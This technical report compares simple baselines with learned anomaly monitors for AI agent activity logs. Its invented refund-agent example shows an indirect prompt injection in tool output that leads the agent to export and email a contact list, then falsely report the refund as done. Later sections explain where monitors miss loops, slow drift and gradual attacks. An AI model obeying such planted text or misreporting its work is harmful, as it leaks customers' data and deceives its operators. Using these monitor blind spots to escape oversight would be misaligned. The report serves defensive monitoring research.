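# Simple baselines and learned anomaly monitors on AI agent activity streams

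## What an agent activity stream is and how a monitor scores it

An anomaly monitor for AI agents is a program that reads a record of an agent's actions and raises an alert when part of it looks unlike normal operation. Some monitors use a model trained on past records, while others apply a simple rule that fits in one line of code, such as counting the agent's steps. The question here is how much a trained model improves on a simple rule. Few studies compare the two directly on agents built from language models, and the results are mixed, so some of the evidence has to come from robots, system logs and sensors.

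*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) defines an agent as a system that works autonomously towards a goal, uses tools such as a web browser or a code executor, runs in a loop, and decides for itself how to do the task. An agent activity stream is the time-ordered log that the software around the agent writes. It contains the tool calls, messages, results and states of one or more agents. An event is one record in the stream. A step is one turn of the agent, usually a tool call and its result. A run is one attempt at a task, from start to finish.

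In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, a single tool event records the function name, the arguments, the result, any error and the working time, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for software records, prescribe operation names such as `invoke_agent` and `execute_tool`. A monitor's designer decides how much of this information to keep. Many learned monitors keep the tool name, arguments and result, as *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) notes. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) keeps much less, mapping each message to one symbol from a list of 6 to 42, depending on the dataset.

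The invented stream below comes from a customer-service agent.

| Event | Step | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | user message | asks for a refund of the duplicate charge on order 4417, and an email to the customer |
| 2 | 1 | tool call | `find_order(4417)` |
| 3 | 1 | result | two charges of $60 on the same day |
| 4 | 2 | tool call | `read_notes(4417)` |
| 5 | 2 | result | delivery notes, plus a planted instruction to mail the contact list to an outside address |
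| 6 | 3 | tool call | `export_contacts(all)` |
| 7 | 3 | result | a file of 2,310 names |
| 8 | 4 | tool call | `send_email` to the outside address, file attached |
| 9 | 4 | result | sent |
| 10 | 5 | agent message | reports that the refund is done |

Event 5 is an indirect prompt injection, which is text that an attacker planted in a tool's output to redirect the agent. Event 6 is anomalous on its own, since refund runs do not normally export contacts. Step 4 is anomalous only in context. Refund runs often send an email, so the tool name is ordinary, but the address, the attachment and the export just before it make the step odd. The run as a whole is anomalous because the agent never issued a refund.

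Some anomalies show up only over stretches longer than a single run. AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents under prompt injection, has runs of three to five calls. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) therefore joins 20 to 30 tasks into sessions of about 51 calls, each belonging to one simulated user. In a "hijack" session, one or two tasks contain an injection, and only the malicious calls count as anomalies. In a "splice" session, the mix of tasks switches partway through to one typical of another user. In a "drift" session, the mix changes gradually instead, and every call can be innocent.

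### Unusual, failed and harmful

An anomaly score measures how unusual something is, but the people who operate the monitor mostly want to know whether the task failed or the agent did damage. The refund stream is a slightly misleading example because it is unusual, failed and harmful all at once. An agent that hits six time-outs and then issues the refund has produced an unusual run with nothing wrong in it. An agent that reads the notes, apologises and hands the customer to a human has failed, though its run may look like hundreds of others. If the company's agents leak the contact list every day, the leak is harmful but not unusual.

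*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) defines a silent failure as one where the agent misses its goal without an error or a crash. The polite hand-over is an example. The paper splits silent failures into omissions, where the agent stops while the goal is still within reach, and harmful actions, where some step puts the goal out of reach. This sense of "harmful" is narrower than the everyday one. The leaked list would not qualify, because the refund remains possible afterwards. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs of language-model agents on airline and retail service tasks and could verify a step that ruined the task in only 66. The rest were omissions, which are hard for an anomaly score to detect because they barely change the shape of a run.

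Published datasets often combine these meanings under one label. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "anomaly" for failed tasks, successful runs with wasted steps, and agents that carry on when they should stop, in roughly equal thirds. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) combines 3,802 runs from a security benchmark, 184 logs of ordinary multi-agent failures, and 836 runs into which GPT-5 had inserted steps that did not belong. One of the inserted steps, a search for new apps to download during a telephone-account task, is out of place but harmless.

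Some attacks in AgentDojo aim only to stop the agent from finishing the user's task. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) points out that the benchmark marks these runs as compromised if and only if the task was left incomplete. An agent that fails on its own therefore gets the same label as one that the attacker stopped. The problem affects only 101 of the 2,294 compromised runs in the paper's test set.

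Unusual behaviour can be harmless. In tests of robot manipulation, *MAIA* (2026) attributes many departures from the normal distribution to harmless variation in speed, contact timing or object position. One response is to flag unusual actions without classifying them as harmful. *Hodoscope* (2026) presents a tool that picks out actions far more common in one group of agent runs than in the others, and leaves a human to judge whether they are misbehaviour.

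### From a prediction to an alert

A learned sequence predictor is a model trained on past streams to predict what comes next. To make a monitor of it, one trains it on normal streams and then runs it alongside new ones. Before each event the model assigns a probability to every event that could follow. The monitor looks up the probability of the event that did follow and takes the negative logarithm:

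surprise = −log₂ P(event | what came before)

With a base-2 logarithm, the score is in bits. An event that was certain scores 0, the result of a fair coin flip scores 1, and a one-in-128 event scores 7.

The simplest predictor of this kind is a table of counts. Cho and colleagues estimate the probability of activity *a* after activity *q* as (count of *a* after *q* + 1) / (count of everything after *q* + number of possible activities). The added 1 keeps an unseen event from getting probability zero and infinite surprise. Suppose the refund agent has six possible activities, namely `find_order`, `read_notes`, `issue_refund`, `send_email`, `export_contacts` and a closing message. Suppose too that its past normal runs contain 122 cases of `read_notes`, followed by `issue_refund` 95 times and by `export_contacts` never. Then:

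- `issue_refund` after `read_notes`: (95 + 1) / (122 + 6) = 0.75, a surprise of 0.42 bits
- `export_contacts` after `read_notes`: (0 + 1) / (122 + 6) = 1/128, a surprise of 7 bits

So the export stands out. The email in step 4 scores far lower, at 2.6 bits, even though it does the damage that the export prepared for. The normal runs contain no exports, so the table has no counts for what follows one, and all six activities get probability 1/6. The closing message scores almost nothing if normal runs usually end with an email and a message. The missing refund gets no score because it is not an event.

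On real traces from language-model agents, Cho and colleagues found that a predictor using only the frequency of each activity had an average surprise of 2.44 bits across five datasets. Adding the previous activity reduced this to 0.93 bits, and the best model they tried, which also used earlier activities, reached about 0.73. Most of the reduction therefore came from one step of memory, at least when the events are symbols from a short list. Their counts covered all observed runs, including failed ones, so activity with low surprise in their data is typical but not necessarily correct.

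When each event is a line of text, a language model can predict it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heavy Log Curation*, do this for system logs. They train the model on attack-free logs and compute each entry's perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability of its tokens. Perplexity is surprise on another scale, where a single token with probability 1/128 has a perplexity of 128. Grislain, of the software company Datadog, describes the same design for security logs. Otsu and colleagues state that the method assumes attacks differ from normal activity in vocabulary, syntax or order. It therefore misses an attacker who uses ordinary commands in an ordinary sequence.

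Some streams consist of numeric vectors, such as positions or a model's internal states, and the score is the distance between the predicted vector and the actual one. For road traffic, *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026) adds the error in a vehicle's predicted position to half the error in its speed.

To judge a whole run, a monitor combines the step scores into one, usually by taking the mean, the maximum, or the mean of the few largest. These methods can give very different results. If the first two calls of the refund run score 0.1 and 1.0 bits and the closing message scores 0.1, the mean over its five steps is 2.2 bits and the maximum is 7. Averaging dilutes the export's high score, which the maximum preserves. But the maximum never falls as a run gets longer, so a monitor that uses it partly measures length.

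Finally, the monitor needs a threshold score above which it flags a run. Naagarajan and Streif set theirs using trusted runs, which later outcomes have shown to be successful. They choose the share of good runs that the monitor may flag, 10% in their main results, and set the threshold so that this share of trusted runs scores above it. This method requires no labeled failures. Each trusted run must stay out of the reference that scores it, because otherwise it would look more normal than a new run would.

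Monitors also differ in when they score a session. Abbasi and colleagues score each session once, after it has ended. In *Dream2Discern* (2026), the monitor predicts failure from the events so far while the agents are still working, before the run's final length is known. A rule based on final length can therefore be used in a later audit but not to stop an agent midway.

### Simple baselines and normal profiles

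A simple baseline is an easy-to-run comparison method that a monitor should beat. A persistence baseline predicts that the next value will equal the last one, so its score is the size of the change. A nearest-neighbour baseline scores an item by its distance to the closest stored normal example. A lookup baseline requires an exact match and flags any item or short sequence that it has not stored. A zero-parameter rule estimates nothing from data and scores by a quantity such as run length.

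These baselines would perform very differently on the refund stream. Persistence over tool names would not help, because every call differs from the one before. Checking the stream's length would not help either, because five steps is normal. A lookup table of consecutive pairs would catch the export as well as the trained predictor.

In security writing, "baseline" means a record of how an entity normally behaves. *ProvAgent* (2026), for example, compares suspicious entities with "benign behavioral baselines". The older word is "profile", which SRI's documentation for NIDES, an intrusion-detection system, defines as a description of a subject's normal, expected behaviour. This report calls such a record a "normal profile". It is part of a learned monitor, whereas a simple baseline is an alternative to the whole monitor.

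### Counting alerts

Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 runs, of which 50 are anomalous.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Normal | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 127 | 873 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of all runs that are anomalous, is 5%. The false-positive rate is the share of normal runs that the monitor flags, 95 of 950, or 10%. Recall is the share of anomalous runs that it flags, 32 of 50, or 64%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are anomalous, 32 of 127, or 25%. About three-quarters of alerts are therefore false, even though the monitor flags only 10% of normal runs.

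Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Abbasi and colleagues give the relation, with π for the base rate:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

At a base rate of 1%, the same monitor's precision falls to 6%. These counts are invented, but they are close to those of a real case. At a 10% false-positive rate, Naagarajan and Streif's detector for language-model agents has a precision of 25% when 5% of runs fail and 6% when 1% fail.

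AUROC, which requires no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous run scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with 0.5 as chance. It does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but a poor guide to what an analyst will face. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested on synthetic agent runs had an AUROC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for each real one.

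These numbers mean little unless we know what a method that learned nothing would score on the same data. In the table above, the monitor gives the right verdict on 88.7% of runs, but a monitor that never raises an alert would be right on 95%. This also happens in published work. Cho and colleagues report an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.904 for an early-warning monitor for coding agents. But 84.3% of runs in that dataset fail, so flagging every run gives 0.914. They report this baseline themselves, and add that their features reach an AUROC of 0.66 partway through a run, compared with 0.5 for flagging every run.

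Prediction scores can mislead in the same way. In *Persistence Floors*, Surazhsky, Elovici and Brafman (2026) study world models, which predict what an agent will observe next. Their own navigation model explained 97.94% of the variance in its target, but copying the previous value explained 99.62%. Of 14 recent world-model papers that reported a figure for prediction quality, 11 gave no reference to compare it with. The four released models they tested beat copying on every visual measure, so leaving out the reference can also hide real skill.

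Naagarajan and Streif provide the reference result for failure detection on language-model agents. Their detector measures how far an agent's internal activations lie from those of trusted runs. It reaches an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.716 for counting steps. The detector is therefore 0.287 above chance and 0.071 above the step count, and the two methods' confidence intervals overlap.

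## Predicting that the next step repeats the last

The persistence baseline scores a number by how much it has changed since the last reading. It also works on other kinds of data, and it needs no training for any of them. For an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text or an image, the score is the distance from the previous embedding. For a symbol such as a tool name, persistence predicts that the same symbol will repeat, and the score is 0 if the prediction is right and 1 if it is wrong.

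### How good a forecast copying is

Copying works when neighbouring values are alike. Autocorrelation measures this. It is the correlation of a series with its own recent past, here with the value one step earlier, and r stands for it below. The simplest series with this property is the first-order autoregressive series:

x_t = m + r(x_{t−1} − m) + e_t

Here m is the mean and e_t is new noise that nothing in the past can predict. Suppose that the series is stationary, meaning that its mean and its variance s² stay the same over time. The variance of x_t is r²s² plus the variance of the noise. Since the total has to be s², the noise has variance s²(1 − r²). Three forecasts then have these mean squared errors:

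- Always predicting the mean: s²
- Persistence: s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r)
- The best possible forecast, m + r(x_{t−1} − m), which leaves only the noise: s²(1 − r²)

Because 1 − r² equals (1 − r)(1 + r), the error of persistence is 2/(1 + r) times the best possible error.

| r | Persistence error | Best possible error | Most that a perfect model can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 s² | 1.00 s² | 50% |
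| 0.5 | 1.00 s² | 0.75 s² | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.20 s² | 0.19 s² | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0.0200 s² | 0.0199 s² | 0.5% |

Copying the last step beats predicting the mean once r, the correlation between consecutive steps, exceeds 0.5. At r = 0.9, a perfect model's squared error is only 5% lower than that of copying. Copying explains 80% of the variance and the perfect model 81%, so 81% can look impressive if the copying baseline isn't reported. For embedding vectors, the ratio between the two errors is the same if every coordinate has the same r.

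The value of r depends partly on how often the monitor takes a reading. If a series has r = 0.9 and the monitor keeps only every tenth value, r falls to 0.35, and copying the last value is then worse than predicting the mean. Logging a process more often therefore makes persistence look stronger, even though the process hasn't changed. Autocorrelation can also inflate the test score of any monitor, because neighbouring steps are not independent examples.

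The derivation applies only to first-order autoregressive series and to models whose only input is the series itself. The position of a robot arm moving at constant speed is highly autocorrelated, yet copying the last position always lags one step behind, while extending the line through the last two positions predicts the next one exactly. A model that also receives the agent's next action may do better than copying too. Copying explained 99.62% of the variance in the navigation series of Surazhsky and colleagues. If that series were first-order autoregressive, r would be about 0.998, and the best possible model of the series could improve on copying by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. The high score for copying does not show that the series is first-order autoregressive, so this would have to be tested on the data.

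### Which event usually follows which

Copying the last step is often a very bad forecast on streams of symbols. In *AutoTool*, Jia and Li (2025) recorded 322 runs of a language-model agent in ScienceWorld, a text simulator of science experiments, with 6,014 tool calls. The agent called `look_around` after 88.7% of its `go_to` calls, so copying would be wrong at least that often after `go_to`. In one of the coding-agent datasets that Cho and colleagues studied, the usual cycle is a shell command, its result, an edit, and the edit's result, so no two consecutive steps match.

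A fairer simple method for symbols is the table of counts introduced earlier, which records which event usually follows which. Fitting it requires only counting. Like persistence, it uses only the last event, and if events in a stream tend to repeat, the counts will reflect that.

The table captures much of what agents do. Jia and Li measured the uncertainty about the next tool at 3.50 bits with no context, 2.52 bits given the last tool, and 1.93 bits given the last two. Some of the drop from 2.52 to 1.93 is probably overfitting, since a table indexed by pairs of tools has thousands of entries and they had only 6,014 calls to fill it. Their system uses this regularity to skip the language model and call the likely next tool directly when it is confident enough, which cut inference costs by up to 30% with similar rates of progress on the tasks.

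Cho and colleagues' figures for language-model agents are more favourable to the table. One step of memory gave 83% to 99% of the improvement from a uniform guess to the best method on each dataset. An LSTM and a Transformer, two kinds of neural network for sequences, came within 0.05 bits of that best method on the logs with few symbols. RPNI, an older algorithm that learns automata with hundreds to tens of thousands of states, did worse than plain event frequencies, averaging 3.40 bits compared with 2.44, because most of its states had too few observations.

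They also asked GPT-4.1 mini to name the next activity in retail customer-service runs. The model was right 27.6% of the time when its prompt contained only the run so far, and 65.1% of the time when the prompt also included the table's probabilities and the fifteen most common continuations. They chose the prompt format using this same dataset, so the 65.1% is probably slightly too high, but the counts clearly contained information that the model could not infer from a single run.

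Results are similar on business-process logs, which record the steps of things like travel permits and requests for payment. *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (Weytjens and Weber, 2026) compared the table with LSTMs, Transformers and fine-tuned language models of up to 4 billion parameters on seven such logs. On most of them the table matched or came close to the billion-parameter models, even though the trained models also received the amounts, the people involved and the elapsed time. Some of these logs are very repetitive, which makes them easy for a table to predict. In the payment log, ten opening sequences account for 78% of the cases to predict.

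System logs from Kubernetes, the software that starts and restarts containers in a data centre, are the clearest counterexample. In *AI-driven Infrastructure Log Analysis*, Arshad and Arshad (2026) collected 86,873 events from 36 test runs of a mobile-network core at Ericsson. They used 24 runs for training, six for tuning and the other six for testing.

| Method | Next-event accuracy |
|---|---|
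| Most common event | 14.1% |
| Table of which event follows which | 72.9% |
| LSTM | 86.1% |
| Transformer | 86.6% |

The Transformer makes about half as many mistakes as the table, but not only because it uses more past events. The neural networks received up to nine earlier events from the same deployment (a group of containers doing one job), along with the deployment's name, how often each event had recurred, how long it had lasted and the time since the previous event, while the table used only one event type. A table with separate counts for each deployment would have shown how much of the gain needs a neural network.

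The arrangement of the stream affected accuracy even more than the choice of model. When Arshad and Arshad fed the Transformer all deployments' events in one interleaved sequence, its accuracy was 67.0%. Splitting the stream by deployment added 19.6 points, more than the 13.7-point gap between the table and the Transformer. Interleaved logs from several agents are probably also harder to predict, since the order in which unrelated agents act is mostly chance.

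### A good forecast can be a poor detector

Forecast error is an average over a stream that is mostly normal, but a detector must score anomalous steps higher than normal ones. When an anomaly lasts, a method with low forecast error can still be a very poor detector.

In this example, the series above has s = 1 and r = 0.9, and a fault raises it by 2 for exactly ten steps. The table below gives the resulting shift in each method's error, divided by the standard deviation of that error on normal steps.

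| Forecast | First anomalous step | Next nine steps | First normal step afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Best possible model | 4.6 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| Always the mean | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 3, persistence raises an alert when the fault begins, none for the next nine steps, and another at the return to normal. It catches one of the ten anomalous steps and raises one false alert. The best possible forecasting model behaves almost identically, because it also starts from the last value, which is already abnormal. This weakness therefore comes from predicting one step ahead using recent values, and more training would not remove it.

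Predicting the mean gives five times the squared error of persistence on this series, but it is the only one of the three methods whose score stays high throughout the fault. A threshold of 1.5 on that score would catch about seven of the ten faulty steps but would also flag about 13% of normal steps.

Persistence flags the first step, which is enough if the operator needs only one alert per incident. It would also get full credit under point adjustment, a scoring convention that credits a whole incident for one flagged step. But the nine silent steps are a serious defect if the operator needs to know whether an agent is in trouble now. Loops cause the same problem. Once an agent starts repeating one call, persistence predicts every further repeat correctly and so raises no alert. If the agent alternates between two calls, the table soon predicts them well too, provided that normal runs contain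 both transitions. Cho and colleagues found that failed runs were longer than successful ones but visited no more distinct states, which they interpreted as cycling through familiar states.

No published study appears to have tested copy-the-last-event persistence as an anomaly detector on language-model agent logs. The closest evidence is again Cho and colleagues' test of whether their table could predict failed runs. They first scored each run by the share of it that the known transitions could reproduce, which gave an AUROC of about 0.50, equivalent to chance. Leaving failed runs out of the counts would have made little difference on the customer-service tasks, because successful and failed runs there used the same transitions at different frequencies.

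The same table was useful once they added outcome labels. They trained a classifier on runs marked as successes or failures, using features such as error rates, message lengths and surprise at each state. It reached AUROCs between 0.774 and 0.941 on eight datasets of real runs by language-model agents. When they based the surprise features on the last two activities instead of one, the average AUROC fell by 0.021. Longer contexts had reduced forecast error on average in their prediction tests, so a change that helps forecasting does not always help detection.

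The Kubernetes study doesn't answer this question, because Arshad and Arshad compared the table with the neural networks only on prediction. They tested the complete Transformer system on six runs with injected faults, and it listed the main affected components every time, but its ranking was less reliable. In one test they killed the processes of one component, and the system ranked another component's failure to fetch an image credential first. That event type was extremely rare in the training data, so a table of counts would also have scored it high. The actual target ranked low because it recovered quickly, and the ranking formula multiplies surprise by the event's count and duration.

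Their training data also included runs with injected faults. The Transformer learned to predict the warning `Unhealthy` well, with an F1 score of 0.893, and it gives the warning a low anomaly score when it predicts it. Operators want this during a routine shutdown, but it could hide a fault if the model has learned to predict the warning after faults that occurred often in training.

### Slow drift

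A slow drift is harder to detect with persistence than a sudden fault because there is no large change at any step. Suppose the same series drifts upwards by 0.05 per step. After 100 steps it is 5 standard deviations above its old mean, and the error of a forecast that always predicts that mean has shifted by the full 5. The error of the best one-step model, which still uses the old mean, has shifted by 1.25 of its own standard deviations. The error of persistence has shifted by only 0.11 of its own, because it includes only the latest step's drift.

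In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) tested slow drift on reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, in four simulated robots. A small neural network predicted each robot's next state from its current state and action, and the monitor tracked the prediction error. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a growing offset to the velocity readings for the remaining 700. The detection rate rose sharply from almost 0% to almost 100% as the drift rate passed a threshold. For the HalfCheetah robot, the threshold ranged from 0.0003 to 0.004 per step, depending on the detector's settings.

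Better forecasting did not lower the threshold. Hong enlarged the network from 128 to 1,024 hidden units, which cut its error on HalfCheetah from 0.254 to 0.145. The detection curves barely changed, because the detector divides the error by its normal spread, which shrank too. The network for Hopper, a one-legged robot, had the lowest normal error of the four, yet it needed the fastest drift before the detector fired.

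Hopper also fell before the alarm could help. At a drift rate of 0.05, it fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, while the detector needed about 50 steps of data. Hopper is an extreme example because it is unstable and falls in about half of episodes even with almost no drift, but it shows that a monitor that waits for evidence to build up can raise the alarm too late.

Hong reports that none of the detectors ever picked up periodic drift, in which the offset swings up and down every 100 steps, and attributes this to positive and negative deviations cancelling out. That explanation is doubtful because squared errors do not cancel. The periodic drift may instead have been too small to detect. At the strongest setting its offset never exceeds 0.5, while a linear drift would reach 350 by the end of the episode. A linear drift that ended at 0.5 would have a rate of about 0.0007, which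 is within or below the range of detection thresholds for all four robots. All of Hong's detectors use the network's error, so we cannot tell from this study how persistence would have compared.

Comparing everything with a fixed record of normal behaviour fails when normal behaviour itself changes, even though the forecast that retains the old mean handles drift best. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five language-model agents that answer questions from memory and learn from one another. Forty of the 50 questions had fixed answers and ten had answers that changed over time. The researchers condensed the agents' answers at each iteration into one number and applied a control chart, a factory quality-control method that raises an alarm when a measurement leaves a band around its reference average.

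With a reference fixed at iterations 100 to 300, the chart raised repeated alarms as the agents kept learning. Using the latest 200 iterations as the reference removed most of these false alarms, but the moving reference also adjusted to an attack. Starting at iteration 400, one agent gave a canned reply increasingly often, up to 75% of the time. The chart raised several alarms in a row when this change took 10 iterations. When the change was spread over 800 iterations, the measurements mostly stayed inside the band, and the other agents' accuracy ended up lower than after the fast attack.

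Helm and colleagues prove why under simplified conditions. After a series shifts by a fixed amount and stays there, a chart with a moving window can detect the shift only until the window fills with shifted values. Its alarm rate then returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate. Persistence uses the shortest possible window, one step, so it flagged only the first of the ten anomalous steps above. They also prove that enough attackers, moving slowly enough, can shift the system by any amount up to a ceiling while keeping the alarm rate as close to normal as they like.

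The proofs assume that normal measurements are independent and do not drift, which was not true of their own simulation. The experiments also used data from later iterations to compute each iteration's summary number, and a live monitor would not have that data. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate honest learning and catch every slow attack. They suggest running the moving chart alongside one that accumulates small deviations, because an attacker would then have to evade both. When Hong tried CUSUM, an accumulating method, on the robots, it raised false alarms more than 95% of the time even without drift, so it would need careful calibration on real agent streams.

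### When a learned predictor learns to copy

Training can turn a learned model into persistence. This can happen in joint-embedding predictive architectures, where an encoder turns each observation into a vector and a predictor forecasts the next vector. Training also determines what the encoder puts in the vector, so it can reduce the error by favoring features that are easy to predict.

The simplest way for a model to reach zero prediction error is to give every observation the same vector, so training methods include penalties to prevent it. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) describes another solution that avoids the penalties. Suppose each video has a noisy background that stays fixed within the video but differs between videos. The encoder copies only the background into the vector, and the predictor returns its input unchanged, which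 is exactly the persistence baseline. The prediction error is zero because the background never changes within a video. The penalties are also zero because the vectors vary between videos and their coordinates are uncorrelated.

The researchers tested the idea on a million synthetic videos of a dot moving across a square, then checked whether a linear readout could recover the dot's position from the vectors. The joint-embedding models did well when the background noise changed in every frame but failed when it stayed fixed within a video. A model trained to reconstruct the image still worked with fixed noise at all but the highest noise levels. Adding a dot that never moved caused a similar drop in performance. The researchers suggest feeding the model differences between frames, adding a hierarchy of slow and fast features, or penalising vectors that stay constant over time.

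An agent's run also has fixed parts, such as the system prompt, the tool list and the customer's account number. A joint-embedding monitor trained on whole records could fill its vectors with these and predict them perfectly, although the experiments with dots do not show that this happens on agent logs.

A model does not necessarily drop whatever is hard to predict. Levy (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argues that earlier accounts looked at each feature separately and missed the relations between them. A traffic light may be unpredictable, for example, but its colour helps a model predict whether the cars will stop. In controlled experiments, Levy found that unpredictable features can become better represented when they help to predict others. By the same reasoning, a model might keep a failed login that changes what the agent does next but lose a leaked file that has no effect on later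 steps.

Anyone evaluating such a monitor can use the last vector as the prediction and compare its error with the predictor's. If the two errors are about equal, the predictor adds nothing over repeating the last step. Even a predictor with a lower error may miss the event of interest, because the vectors may have left it out. A readout like the one Sobal and colleagues used for the dot would test for that, for instance by trying to recover from the vector which tool the agent called and where it sent the data.

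## Distance to the nearest past example

The persistence baseline compares each step with the one before it, so its score drops when an anomaly lasts. Fitting a nearest-neighbour baseline means saving a fixed set of trusted examples. The baseline then compares each item with those examples, so its score stays high as long as the stream looks unlike all of them.

The item can be an event, a window of several events or a whole run. The monitor turns it into a vector, measures the distance to every stored vector, and averages the k smallest distances:

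score = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

Here d₁ is the distance to the closest stored example, d₂ the distance to the next closest, and so on. Suppose a monitor for the refund agent describes each run by its number of tool calls and the kilobytes it emailed out. The store holds four trusted runs, one of which (D) sent an unusually large but legitimate receipt. The two new runs are a leak with 5 calls and 10 kilobytes, and a slow but harmless run with 8 calls and 2 kilobytes.

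| Trusted run | Tool calls | Kilobytes sent | Distance to the leak | Distance to the slow run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 9.06 | 4.12 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 9.00 | 3.16 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 8.00 | 3.00 |
| D | 5 | 9 | 1.00 | 7.62 |

With k = 1, the leak scores 1.00 and the slow run 3.00, so the monitor ranks the harmless run as more suspicious. With k = 3, the leak scores 6.00 and the slow run 3.43, so the monitor ranks them correctly. A larger k stops one odd example in the store from hiding an attack, but it also penalises behaviour that is normal but rare. For example, an exact copy of run D would score 0 with k = 1 and 5 with k = 3.

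The choice of features matters at least as much. If the monitor records megabytes instead of kilobytes, the leak's score at k = 3 falls to 0.006 and the slow run's score is 3.00, because the amount of data hardly affects the distance. The usual remedy is to divide each feature by its normal spread, but someone still has to choose the features. A monitor that counted only tool calls would give the leak a score of 0 at k = 3.

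The distances above are Euclidean. Cosine distance, which is common for text embeddings, compares only the directions of two vectors, so the cosine distance between run C and a run with 10 calls and 4 kilobytes is zero. The Euclidean distance between them is 5.4.

Window length involves a similar trade-off. `send_email` is an ordinary event for the refund agent, but `export_contacts` followed by `send_email` is not, so a window of two events catches the pair and a window of one misses it. But a longer window needs more trusted runs in the store before ordinary behaviour stops looking new, because the agent's six activities can form 36 pairs and 46,656 sequences of six.

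### Tables of exact sequences

If the distance is 0 for an exact match and 1 for anything else, the nearest-neighbour baseline with k = 1 becomes the lookup baseline, which flags anything it has not stored.

Security researchers tried this on ordinary programs in the 1990s. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, monitored system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as opening or reading a file. They slid a short window along the calls of a normal program and recorded which call could follow which, and at what distance. One of their examples is this normal trace:

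`open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close`

With a window of four calls, the table records that `read` or `getrlimit` can come directly after `open`, that `mmap` can come two places after it, and so on. If a new trace has `open` in place of the fourth call, four of its 18 pairs are missing from the table, a mismatch rate of 22%.

For the mail program sendmail, 112 test messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 table entries at a window of six. Almost no new entries appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Other programs checked against sendmail's table had mismatch rates of about 5% to 32%. Successful attacks on sendmail had rates of 0.3% to 4.2%.

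These results do not include a realistic false-positive rate. Forrest and colleagues added every mismatch from their normal messages to the table, so those messages scored zero by construction. They expected the table to miss intruders who log in with a stolen password and attacks that exploit timing without causing an unusual error. The table does not record the arguments of each call, so it would not distinguish an email to a customer from one to a thief.

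*Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) added normal data from live use. *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, 1999) compared a lookup table of whole six-call sequences with more elaborate methods on nine datasets. The lookup monitor counted how many of the last 20 sequences were missing from its table and raised an alert when the count exceeded a threshold. Its strongest competitor was a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the program moves between unobserved states, each with its own probabilities of producing each call.

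At suitable thresholds, the table and the hidden Markov model both detected 96.9% of intrusions on average. A system that learned rules for predicting the next call detected 95.3%. False-positive rates varied more between programs than between methods. The hidden Markov model was slightly more accurate on average, but on the largest dataset it took about two months to train, while the other methods took a few hours.

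The comparison somewhat favoured the Markov model, as Warrender and colleagues note, because one misplaced call can break several overlapping sequences in the table, while the model makes a single decision about it. Detection was also fairly easy, because one alert anywhere in an intrusion counted as a success, and the intrusion in the printing data consisted of 1,001 print jobs.

They also tried a version of the table that flagged rare sequences as well as unseen ones. It did consistently worse because a few sequences repeat so often in long traces that many other normal sequences look rare by comparison.

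Warrender and colleagues concluded that system calls are regular enough for simple methods to work, and that the choice of data stream probably matters more than the choice of model. Arshad and Arshad's Kubernetes results are consistent with this, since splitting the log by deployment helped more than replacing the table of counts with a Transformer.

### Pairs that have interacted before

A lookup table can also store who contacts whom, which is relevant when agents message each other. *Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction* (Poursafaei, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced EdgeBank, which predicts that two parties will interact if they have done so before. One version stores every past pair, and the other stores only recent ones. The researchers compared both versions with five neural networks on 13 datasets, including company emails, flights and United Nations votes.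 None of the datasets came from AI agents.

The standard test mixes real interactions with an equal number of fake ones, made by replacing the recipient at random. In this test, EdgeBank beat complex neural networks on several datasets, including the Enron emails and LastFM listening records.

The way the test creates its fakes explains much of this. EdgeBank answers only yes or no, so its AUROC simplifies to:

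AUROC = (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2

Recall is the share of real interactions EdgeBank predicts, and the false-positive rate is the share of fakes it accepts. If 20% of real interactions are between new pairs, recall is 80%. In a large network where most pairs never interact, a random fake is almost never in the table, so the false-positive rate is close to 0 and the AUROC is about 0.90.

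If all the fakes are instead pairs that have interacted in the past but are not interacting now, the version that remembers everything accepts all of them. Its AUROC falls to 0.40, even though the table and the real interactions are unchanged.

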